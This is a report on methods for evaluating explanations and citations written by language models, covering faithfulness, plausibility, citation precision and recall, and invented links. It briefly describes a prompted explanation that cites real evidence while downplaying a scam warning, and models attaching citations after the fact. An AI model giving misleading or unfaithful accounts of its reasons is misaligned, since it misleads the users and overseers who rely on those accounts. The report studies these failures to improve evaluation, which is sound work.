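# How to evaluate explanations written by language models: citation, interpretation, faithfulness and plausibility

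## What there is to measure in an explanation

A language model produces text by predicting which words come next. When asked, it can also explain why its answer is right, why another program turned down a loan application, or why a claim follows from a set of documents. In this report, an explanation is any text by a language model that gives the grounds for an answer, a decision or a claim. When the model explains its own answer, the text is a self-explanation. This includes the step-by-step reasoning many models write before answering, if someone reads it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

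People use these texts to decide whether to rely on a result, so their quality matters, and quality has several aspects. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) considers three: whether an explanation reflects the model's computation, whether users find it understandable, and whether it helps them achieve their goals. Explanations that cite evidence need finer distinctions, because a text can quote real evidence and misread it, or cite a sound source that the model never used, and an overall quality score can hide either fault.

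### One bank message, two explanations

*Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of scam warnings. In one example, a message tells the reader that the bank has suspended their account and that they must update their details immediately or lose access. A detector, a small model that sorts scams from ordinary messages, flags it. GradientSHAP, an attribution method, then estimates how much each word pushed the detector towards "scam". It picks out the mention of the bank account, "suspended", "update" and the threat to lock the account. A larger language model turns this into an explanation for the user.

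According to explanation A, the message is risky because claiming that an account is suspended and demanding instant action are common phishing tactics, used to trick people into handing over their financial credentials. Explanation B cites the same words as signs of routine security, because banks do suspend accounts and ask for updates to prevent fraud.

An and colleagues produced B by instructing the model to keep the references to the detector's words while weakening the warning. The example therefore shows that such a text is possible, but not how often models write one unprompted. Such texts are still a concern, because both people and automatic judges continued to see a fair amount of evidence in them.

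Two additions make the example more useful. Both are constructed, and neither comes from An and colleagues.

- *The help page.* The bank has a page with two sentences on it: "We may suspend an account temporarily if we suspect fraud. We will never ask you to update your details by message." Explanation A cites the page for the statement that the bank never asks for updates by message. Explanation B cites it for the statement that the bank suspends accounts when it suspects fraud.
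- *The self-classifying variant.* There is no detector. The language model reads the message itself, answers "scam", and gives explanation A as its reason.

### What to check the explanation against

In the original example, the explanation is about the detector's decision, so it should be checked against the detector's verdict and the words that influenced that verdict. What happened inside the language model that wrote the explanation doesn't matter here. The evaluation has to test both whether the explanation matches the attribution and whether the attribution matches the detector. Researchers often test only the first. *How good is my story?* (2024) scores written narratives against a table of SHAP values (attribution scores of the same family), and acknowledges that a narrative matching the table is faithful to the prediction model only if the table is.

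Even matching the table is hard. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checks whether a narrative correctly states each feature's value, its sign (whether it counted for or against the person) and its rank in importance. Every model stated at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. Models got signs wrong more often, and most often on a German credit dataset. The sign errors there arose mainly because some features that had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account, sound like bad news. The language model's expectations about credit overrode the table. This is the same kind of error as in explanation B, but here nobody had asked the model to make it.

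Sentences that cite the help page are checked against that page, which would support them equally well if a bank clerk had written them. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution. They contrast it with contributive attribution, which looks for the training documents that led the model to produce the output. They point out that checking a model's facts against an outside collection does little to explain why the model produced them. Some uses need both kinds of attribution, such as drafting a legal document with a model, where the user wants to know that the text follows local law and which earlier documents it borrows from.

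In the self-classifying variant, the reference is the language model itself, which makes an explanation difficult to test because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons. Sun notes that the decision process is not directly observable, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies may capture different aspects. An evaluator can change the message and see whether the answer changes, or intervene on the model's internal computations. The help page can't be used to check the model's reasons, because Explanation A could agree with all of it and still misreport why the model answered "scam".

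Sentences in the same explanation may need to be checked against different references. In explanation A, the sentence about urgency has to be checked against the detector, and the sentence about the bank's policy against the page. It therefore helps to sort the sentences by reference before scoring them.

### Seven properties

Evidence citation means only pointing to a passage or to words in the message. It is easy to check, and A and B both do it. The properties in the table require more. They are ordered only for convenience, because passing one check doesn't imply passing another, and the last row leads back to the first.

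| Property | Question asked | What the judge must see | How an explanation can pass this check and fail the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the cited passage, read on its own, show the statement to be true? | The statement and the passage | The help page bears out the statement, but the model wrote it from memory and attached the page afterwards. |
| Source reliance | Did the statement depend on the passage it cites? | The model's output with the passage present, removed or altered, or its internal computations | The model did use the page, but the explanation mentions only "bank policy" and looks generic. |
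| Perceived grounding | How strongly does the explanation appear to rest on specific evidence? | The message and the explanation | B repeats "suspended" and "update", then calls them routine. |
| Semantic alignment | Does the explanation give the evidence the sense and direction it has in the source or in the explained decision? | The explanation, plus the full source or the detector's verdict and key words | In the variant, A treats urgency as a warning sign, in line with the answer "scam", but the bank's name alone drove that answer. |
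| Faithfulness | Does the explanation report what produced the model's answer? | The explanation, plus the model's answers to altered messages or its internal computations | "I answered 'scam' because the message names a bank" is accurate and convinces nobody. |
| Plausibility | How convincing is the explanation to a person? | The message, the answer and the explanation | A convinces a security analyst, but the reader is a worried customer who needs to know what to do next. |
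| Appropriateness | How well does the explanation fit the case, the reader and the use? | The same, plus who will read it and why | Clear advice for the customer cites the help page for a phone number that is not on it, so support fails. |

The third column determines what a score can mean. An and colleagues showed their judges the message and the explanation, but not the list of words that had influenced the detector. The judges could therefore see whether an explanation referred to specific cues, but not whether the detector had used those cues. Calling the score simply "grounding" would be misleading. An and colleagues instead named it "perceived evidence grounding", and they state that it does not measure attribution faithfulness.

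Appropriateness also has a narrower meaning when applied to citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, ask that a citation be relevant and meaningful. In their example, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer cites three sources for the book's title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months", the fact the user wanted. An average over all the citations could still be very high.

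### Why plausibility cannot stand in for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that many researchers conflate the two or never name which one they are measuring. An explanation can have one without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will get good at producing what people find convincing, but nothing in that training ties its output to how the decision was made.

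Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to look further and the consequences are legal.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people which explanations are faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Raters can only report whether an explanation makes sense to them, which is a measure of plausibility. Comparing a model's explanation with a human-written one doesn't measure faithfulness either, since the human's explanation records how a person thinks the task should be done. If the model is wrong, a faithful explanation should expose its bad reason, but the human reference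 contains a good one. The comparison is a doubtful measure even of plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a single reference ignores the other valid explanations a person might have given.

Some experimental evidence now supports the pessimism about human readers. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered multiple-choice questions about which steps in a model's written reasoning depended on which others. Across 4,000 responses, most people scored just above chance and nobody exceeded 50%. Neither a technical background nor frequent use of AI helped.

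That result applies to people who have only the text to go on. People can still take part in faithfulness tests by reading an explanation and predicting what the model will do with a changed message. Comparing the prediction with the model's actual output shows whether it was right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its test on predictions of this sort. The observer's opinion of the explanation doesn't affect the score.

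An explanation that improves users' decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of a similar benefit, whether a justification helps a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and explicitly sets aside whether the justification reflects the model's thinking. The imaginary highlighter could score well on this measure. That may be fine for evaluators who want to help users catch errors, as long as they don't report the result as faithfulness.

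Jacovi and Goldberg also thought yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness were unproductive, because an explanation simplifies, and a determined critic can always find some input where it doesn't match the model. They asked evaluators to report instead how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, and on which kinds of input. For the self-classifying variant, an evaluator would learn far more from "named the deciding cue in 70 of 100 altered messages" (an invented figure) than from "unfaithful".

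### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

The word "faithfulness" has at least two established uses in the literature besides Jacovi and Goldberg's, so readers who expect their definition will be confused.

In work on summaries and on question answering it often means agreement with a text that the model has in front of it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, speak of content "unfaithful to the input document". The metric in Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for an evaluation library, follows the same usage. It splits a response into claims and computes

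$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved passages support}}{\text{all claims in the response}}$$

In its worked example, the passage says Einstein was born on 14 March 1879 in Germany. The response has the right country but the wrong day, so the passage supports one of its two claims and the score is 0.5. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula under explainability and transparency. That is a stretch, because a model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would still score 1 whenever its memory agreed with them. Like this formula, "claim-citation faithfulness" in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) measures support, in this case whether a citation supports its claim.

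Other researchers use "faithful" to mean that the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those the system retrieved, if it supports the statement, and if it causally affected the statement. Suppose a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then attaches a document containing the same fact. Its output is identical to that of a model that relied on the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes from this that an evaluator has to look inside the model. Source reliance, as the table defines it, is only the causal condition. It is useful to keep it separate from support because a model can also draw on a document and write something the document does not contain.

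Wallat and colleagues mention all three uses of "faithfulness": "answer faithfulness", which earlier work used to mean support; their own "citation faithfulness"; and the sense used in research on explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many researchers mix up agreement with the input and accuracy about the model's reasoning.

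From here on, "faithfulness" means only what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by it, and "support" and "source reliance" keep those names even where a paper uses different ones. Source reliance can fairly be seen as faithfulness applied to citations, and Wallat and colleagues do treat a citation written along with the answer as a kind of self-explanation. The two terms stay separate here because the tests differ and many readers use a citation only to check the fact.

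The inputs to an unfamiliar metric are a more reliable guide to what it measures than its name. A metric that takes only a statement and a passage measures support. One that reruns the model without the passage is meant to measure source reliance. One that changes the question or the model's internals, and checks whether the effect matches the explanation, is at least meant to measure faithfulness.

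### Entailment, precision, recall and F1

Most automatic checks of support rely on entailment. A passage entails a statement if a person who read it would conclude that the statement is most likely true. Entailment is looser than logical proof, and it doesn't always work in reverse. The help page's "We will never ask you to update your details by message" entails that the bank sends no texts asking for updated details. But the absence of such texts doesn't entail the help page's claim, because the bank might still send such emails. Worledge and colleagues describe an everyday version for human annotators, who judge whether "According to P, s" holds for a source P and a statement s. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment measures tracked people's judgements of summaries better than the standard metrics did.

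An entailment check tests one statement at a time, which limits the problems it can catch. The help page entails explanation B's statement that the bank suspends accounts when it suspects fraud, but the next sentence on the page undercuts B's use of that statement.

Precision and recall count two different kinds of error. Both need gold labels, meaning human-checked verdicts (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, indicates how consistently people give them). Suppose the gold list contains four passages relevant to the bank message, and an explanation cites three passages, two of which are on the list. Precision is the share of cited passages that belong there, 2/3. Recall is the share of listed passages that the explanation cites, 2/4. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

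$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.57$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An explanation that cites one correct passage and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Its F1 is 0.4, while the ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.63.

*ProvenAI* (2026) applies these formulas to the titles of cited documents. A title counts as a match if the number of words it shares with a gold title, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles, reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 1, the titles must consist of the same words. At the looser threshold of 0.34, "Account suspension help" would match "Account closure help" because they share two of four distinct words. A high F1 means that the model cited documents whose titles match or resemble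 the gold titles. *ProvenAI* scores the correctness of the answer and the influence of each document separately.

In other research on citations, precision and recall refer to support. Precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. The gold labels record whether a given passage supports a given statement, and there is no list of approved documents. Two papers that both report an F1 of 0.8 may therefore have used the same formula to measure different things.

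## Checking whether cited sources support the explanation

When citation precision and recall measure support, calculating them is the last step of a longer procedure. The evaluator splits the explanation into statements, pairs each statement with its citations, checks that the cited sources exist and are on topic, and then decides whether they support the statement. The early steps can change the final score a great deal, even though they look clerical.

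### Splitting the text and pairing it with citations

Most evaluators split an explanation into sentences. A sentence may contain several facts, so one wrong date can make an otherwise correct sentence fail. Ragas avoids this by splitting the text into single facts, but this adds a step that can go wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) kept whole sentences for that reason, and failed a sentence if any part of it failed. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) judged each summary as a whole. Two sentences can each match the source and still mislead when combined, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

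Pairing citations with the sentences they support is hard because a citation at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or all of them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a parser that applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the same passage. They argue that models usually cite this way, but the rule can also apply a citation to sentences it wasn't meant to cover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to match citations to sentences by meaning. The two rules can give different counts of uncited statements for the same text, so evaluators should report which one they used.

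Some statements need no citation. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, made no allowance for this because nearly every sentence in their data needed a source. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, had annotators trace each statement to its origin. About 87% drew on the retrieved passages, 9.3% followed from earlier statements in the answer, 3.1% came from the model's own knowledge and 0.6% repeated the question. Xu and colleagues exempt the last three groups from scoring.

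Repeating the question does not require a citation. Exempting facts that the model states from memory is more doubtful when the text is an explanation, because the reader has no way to check them. It seems safer to count these facts as uncited.

### Whether the source exists and is on topic

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers a simple test for invented links. A program requests each web address and, if the request fails, looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy means the page once existed and has since disappeared. If there is no copy, the test counts the link as invented.

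The test covered ten commercial models and research agents from three companies. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open and 3% to 13% were invented. The two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But most of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about deep research agents in general.

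Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds. That is debatable, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as invented. Many academic publishers also block automated visitors, and counting blocked links as failures would add more errors. In a second dataset, blocked links made up 7% to 17% of all links, depending on the model. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of them in a real browser, found nearly all of them live, and left blocked links out of the failures.

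Invented links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let models check their own links and replace the bad ones, the share that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the two other models. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links.

The next check is whether the page is on topic. Onweller and colleagues give a language model the statement and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and ask whether both concern the same subject. This is useful only for filtering out gross errors. Explanations A and B of the bank message both pass when they cite the help page, but so would an explanation that cited another bank's fraud policy.

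### Asking people whether the source supports the statement

Rashkin and colleagues proposed the human protocol on which much later work builds, under the name Attributable to Identified Sources. It has two stages.

1. The annotator sees the statement, along with any earlier conversation, but not the source. The question is whether all of the information in the statement is understandable. If not, the annotator stops there.
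2. The annotator sees the source and decides, with the "according to the source" test described earlier, whether it supports everything in the statement.

The source is hidden in the first stage because people who can see it fill in the gaps in vague sentences without noticing. Suppose an explanation contains "The bank never does this." A reader with the help page open will assume that "this" means asking for updates by message, and will judge the sentence clear. A reader without the page can see that "this" might equally mean suspending accounts. Rashkin and colleagues found that annotators were strict about clarity only when they could not see the source.

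In the second stage, the annotator judges the meaning of the statement in its context. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator has to check the full proposition, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, though the annotator has to do the subtraction. The instructions are otherwise strict, and a statement fails if it has misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

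Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators. Five of them judged each item, and the majority decided. By the end, an annotator needed about 73 seconds to judge an answer in a conversation and more than four minutes to judge a news summary. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether the source supported a statement, with Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like Cohen's kappa that allows more than two annotators) between 0.69 and 0.79. Their agreement on whether a statement was understandable ranged more widely, from 0.46 for summaries to 0.91 for one set of conversations.

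Two of the researchers also annotated 50 items from each of two datasets, and their verdicts matched the team's less well. The alpha for support was 0.54 on conversations and 0.61 on summaries. The alpha for whether a summary was understandable was −0.04, no better than chance. The researchers were stricter, often because the source and the statement named a person differently and they were unsure whether it was the same person. High agreement within a trained team may therefore partly reflect shared leniency, and having someone outside the team annotate a sample can help reveal this.

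### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues turned this test into an automatic score for a benchmark called ALCE, and most later metrics are variations on that score. A verifier, which in ALCE is a model trained on entailment, outputs $\phi(\text{text}, s) = 1$ if it classifies the text as entailing statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be the set of passages that $s$ cites.

*Citation recall* is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and all of its cited passages, joined together, entail it:

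$$C \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{all of } C,\ s) = 1$$

The recall of the whole text is the average over its statements.

*Citation precision* is scored for each citation. A citation $c$ is superfluous if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it:

$$\phi(c,\ s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \text{ without } c,\ s) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not superfluous. The precision of the text is the average score of its citations.

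In a longer, hypothetical version of the bank example, an explanation of the suspicious message contains five statements, and the bank's website has a few more pages than in the original.

| Statement | What it cites | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1. The bank never asks customers to update their details by message. | The help page, and a page on choosing a PIN | 1 | 1 of 2 |
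| S2. The bank may suspend an account if it suspects fraud. | The help page | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S3. The bank closes a suspended account after 24 hours. | A page on types of account, which doesn't mention this | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| S4. You can report the message by phone on a Sunday. | A page telling customers to phone the fraud line about scam messages, and a page stating that the fraud line is open every day | 1 | 2 of 2 |
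| S5. Scammers often use threats to hurry people. | Nothing | 0 | none to score |
| **Total** | | **3/5** | **4/6** |

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{4}{6}}{\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{4}{6}} \approx 0.63$$

In S1, the PIN page supports nothing and the help page is enough without it, so the PIN page is superfluous. In S4, neither page is enough alone, but the two together are, so both count. If S1 had cited two pages that each stated the policy in full, both would also have counted. Gao and colleagues intended this, because people often cite a second source to add credibility, and readers may welcome one for something like medical advice.

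S3 and S5 both get a recall of 0, but only S3 lowers precision. A model could therefore raise its precision to 4/5 by deleting S3's bad citation and leaving the unsupported statement in place. Measuring only precision would count this as an improvement, even though it doesn't help the reader.

Gao and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgments. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Agreement on precision was lower partly because the verifier cannot detect partial support, whereas the annotators gave credit to a citation that supported part of a statement. Human precision was one to two points higher than automatic precision in five of six comparisons.

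The metric has some failure modes that a user should know about.

- *Copying.* A system that pastes in the top search result and cites it gets an almost perfect citation score. Gao and colleagues therefore score the fluency and correctness of answers separately.
- *Selecting on the score.* When they sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, that recall overstated the human figure by three to five points. Without the selection, the two had been within about two points of each other.
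- *A missing condition in the code.* Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that his own program gave credit to single citations even when the joined passages failed the entailment test. Logically this should hardly happen, but verifiers are inconsistent and his cut off long inputs. Adding the condition lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.51 on one dataset, with no change to the answers.

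### All-or-nothing or partial support

Xu and colleagues object to yes-or-no verdicts for two reasons. First, a citation that entails the statement gets full credit even when the system had a much better source available. In their example, the script of a science-fiction film supports a statement about inertia, but a physics book would have been a better source. Second, a citation that supports only half of a statement gets no credit, even if no better source was available and the partial support would still have helped a reader.

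Their annotators see every passage the system retrieved, including those it did not cite. For each statement that needs a source, they first edit the citations, deleting any that are misleading, substandard or redundant and adding any that supply missing evidence, more detail or more credibility. They then rate the citations from 1 to 5. Editing first gives them a reason for the rating, which a misleading citation should lower more than a redundant one. Annotators left about two-thirds of the citations unchanged, and the alpha for the ratings was 0.77.

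Automatic scores that follow the same procedure had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for ALCE-style recall. That comparison favors the new method, because the human raters followed the guidelines it was built on and because it used GPT-4o, while the ALCE-style score used an older and much smaller verifier. A recall score that also used GPT-4o and added an intermediate level for partial support reached 0.61, so much of the gap may come from the better verifier and the added level.

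Three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) are a sensible compromise for many purposes. If the page cited in S3 had supported half of the statement, recall would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The treatment of S5 affects the score more. Because S5 is general knowledge, Xu and colleagues would exempt it if no retrieved passage contained it. Recall would then be 0.75 and F1 about 0.71 for the same text.

### How much text one citation covers

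A citation may point to a sentence, a paragraph or an entire web page. Short units are easier for a person to check, so many benchmarks use them. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether short units also work well for models. They cut the same documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models to answer questions and cite the chunks. They compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text.

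Scores were lowest with very short chunks and usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences. When Llama 3.3 70B cited between four and seven sentences in total, its citation F1 was 0.51 with single-sentence chunks and 0.69 with four-sentence chunks. Overall answer correctness barely changed. Short chunks probably scored lower because sentences depend on their neighbours. In the bank example, the sentence "We will never ask you to update your details by message" doesn't name the bank, so a strict verifier might not accept it as support for S1 without the rest of the page.

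Part of the gain may come from the scoring, though. Wang and colleagues compute recall on all the cited text together, so chunk size has no direct effect on it. But precision is the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant. If one sentence in eight is relevant, citing the eight sentences separately gives a precision of 1/8, while citing them as one chunk gives a precision of 1.

A comparison between systems means little unless they cite units of the same size, because changing the size can change the ranking. On statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than two much larger models with two-sentence chunks, but both larger models scored higher than it with four-sentence chunks.

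### Several valid sources for one fact

Some benchmarks compare citations with a list of gold passages instead of testing entailment. This method fails when a document states the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks on long documents with charts and tables. In the first benchmark, about 20% of the questions in the main sample had an exact copy of a required fact outside the gold passages, often in a sentence that restated a chart. In the second, 28% of the questions had a passage outside the gold list that supplied a required fact by itself. An answer that cited one of these other passages instead of the gold one lost marks both for the valid citation and for missing the gold passage.

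To fix this, Yuan and colleagues list every passage that establishes each fact. Precision is then the share of an answer's citations that appear on this longer list. A gold passage counts toward recall if the answer cites it, or if the answer's other citations cover all the facts that passage supports. When they rescored 91 published systems this way, one rose from 20th place to 4th and another fell from 9th to 19th.

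A language model made the original annotations. Two people then checked a sample of 60 questions and confirmed most of the copies. They also found copies in 4 of the 30 questions that the model had marked as having none, so repetition is probably more common than these figures indicate.

Entailment metrics such as ALCE avoid this problem because they accept any passage that supports the statement. This is a drawback when the evaluator wants the most authoritative source, because the metrics accept a blog post that repeats a bank's terms and conditions as readily as the terms and conditions themselves.

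### Citations to compressed text

Systems that read many pages often summarize them first, and the model that writes the explanation sees only the summaries. An evaluator can check the citations against either the summaries or the original pages. Mody tested a program that compressed retrieved passages to about 8% of their length. Citation precision was 0.86 when he checked the answers against the summaries and 0.12 when he checked them against the sources. A method that selected whole sentences without rewriting them scored 0.49 in both checks.

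The true gap is probably smaller than the one between 0.86 and 0.12. The summaries carried no links to their sources, so Mody had to search for matching source sentences automatically. His search considered ten candidates for each summary and required a single one to entail the whole summary, which is hard to meet when a summary combines several sentences. The same verifier chose the matches and scored the citations, and nobody compared its judgments with human ones. Even so, a high score against a summary is no evidence that the original page supports the statement. Evaluators should check the original page because that is the one readers will open.

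When a statement fails against the original, it helps to know where the error arose. Hirsch and colleagues check each component of a research system against its own inputs, and sort errors into four types:

- *hallucination*, where the inputs do not support the statement;
- *uncited input reliance*, where the inputs support it, but only with text that had no citation;
- *uncited output*, where the cited inputs support it, but the component dropped the citation;
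- *insufficient citations*, where the component kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

On 50 sentences, this method gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. In three open-source systems, components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of sentences, while a component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports arose in the main agent that assembled the text, and most of those were lost or missing citations. Such errors are easier to fix than invented facts because the evidence exists and only needs to be cited.

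### Restoring hidden citations

Most automatic metrics test each sentence in isolation, which is a problem when a sentence's meaning depends on those around it. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, designed a test that keeps the context. They hide the markers that cite one passage, show annotators that passage and the whole explanation, and ask which sentences should cite it. If the original citations were accurate, annotators should put them back where they were. Precision is the share of the annotator's chosen sentences that originally cited the passage, and recall is the share of the sentences originally citing the passage that the annotator chose.

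The explanations concerned 100 political and viral claims. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each received a claim, its verdict and some evidence, and explained the verdict with citations. Five crowd workers from a pool of 68 who had passed pilot tests annotated each explanation. In some test questions, the right answer was that no sentence should cite the passage.

GPT-4's explanations scored highest, with an F1 of 0.63 when people selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 selected it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.53 and Llama 2 about 0.49. Scores varied widely between explanations, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. These models are now several generations old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

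Xing and colleagues also gave the task to language models, which matched the human choices better than entailment models did. Using language models let them hide every citation in turn instead of one per explanation. With GPT-4 as the annotator, 31% of GPT-4's explanations counted as fully attributed when people had selected the evidence, against 9% when GPT-4 had selected it. They conclude that human selection of evidence is essential, but the human annotators gave GPT-4's explanations higher scores when GPT-4 had selected the evidence. The 31% figure also depends on the judge, since it was 66% with GPT-3.5 and 19% with Mistral. Judges often disagree about support, and a later section covers how to choose one.

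Correct citations can score low on this test. If two passages contain the same fact, an annotator may reasonably attach the hidden one to a sentence that cites the other. A high score also doesn't prove that the sources support the explanation. Suppose an explanation wrongly states that the bank asks for updates by message, and cites the help page. An annotator could well restore that citation, because no other sentence is about the same thing. The test is best at finding misplaced citations, so evaluators should also check directly whether the sources support the explanation.

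### Links, relevance and support in long research reports

Onweller and colleagues ran the whole procedure on research reports by 14 models. A language model scored support as 1 if the cited page backed the facts in a statement or was consistent with them, and 0 if it contradicted them, omitted them or left the matter uncertain. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic. Support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks on a few citations and sees relevant pages would greatly overestimate how well the sources support the report.

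They then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: on topic | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
| 50 | 97% | 38% | 98% | 61% |
| 150 | 99% | 17% | 100% | 58% |

Support fell by 42 percentage points on average, while links and relevance barely changed. Onweller and colleagues think the models are overloaded with information and mix up facts from different pages. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A model that has searched more may make more ambitious claims, which are harder to support. It may also cite less often per sentence, and the pairing rule would then assign each source more sentences than it was cited for. The researchers calibrated their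 judge on only 50 to 100 verdicts and don't report its agreement with people. The decline for GPT-5.4 is too steep to dismiss as noise in the judge, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

### What support leaves untested

An answer can get a perfect support score even if the model didn't use its sources. Rashkin and colleagues included two models that answered questions without seeing the document. Annotators still found that the document supported 22% to 25% of the models' understandable answers. Testing whether a model used a source requires a different kind of experiment, which the next section describes.

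Nor does support settle whether the explanation draws the right conclusion from its evidence, as explanation B illustrates.

The score also holds only for the version of the page that the evaluator read. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) treats the recoverability of evidence as a separate property, because a system can cite the right passage in a document that someone later overwrites. Evaluators can easily solve this by keeping a dated copy of each cited page.

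Finally, the source may be wrong. Huang and colleagues note that a cited paper can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that checking citations can't verify statements that have none. Checking statements against the wider literature is much harder than checking them against their citations. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to verify statements from research reports in their own fields, and mixed in some that the researchers already knew to be correct or incorrect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these known statements correctly. Four in five contained planted errors, so the specialists must have missed many of them. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI systems instead of checking from scratch.

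## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A model can answer from memory and attach a correct citation afterwards, as in the Berlin example. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and an evaluator who wants to measure how much a model relies on its sources has to check for it.

Some systems can't have used the sources they cite, because they write the whole answer before searching for supporting documents. Testing is needed when the model sees the documents first and writes the citations along with the text.

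Wallat and colleagues list two things that should hold if the model relied on the document it cites. Changing the relevant information in that document should change the statement, or make the model rely on other evidence or on memory instead. Adding irrelevant material elsewhere should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same.

### Planting the model's own words in another passage

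The planting probe tests whether irrelevant material can move a citation.

1. Give the model a question and some passages, and get an answer with citations.
2. Copy a few words from one cited statement and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for it. Leave the original passage in place.
3. Rerun the model with the same prompt, find the matching statement in the new answer, and see whether it now cites the doctored passage.

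In the bank example, an evaluator could copy a few words from explanation A's statement about updates into a page on choosing a PIN. If the model then cites the PIN page instead of the help page, shared wording was enough to change the citation.

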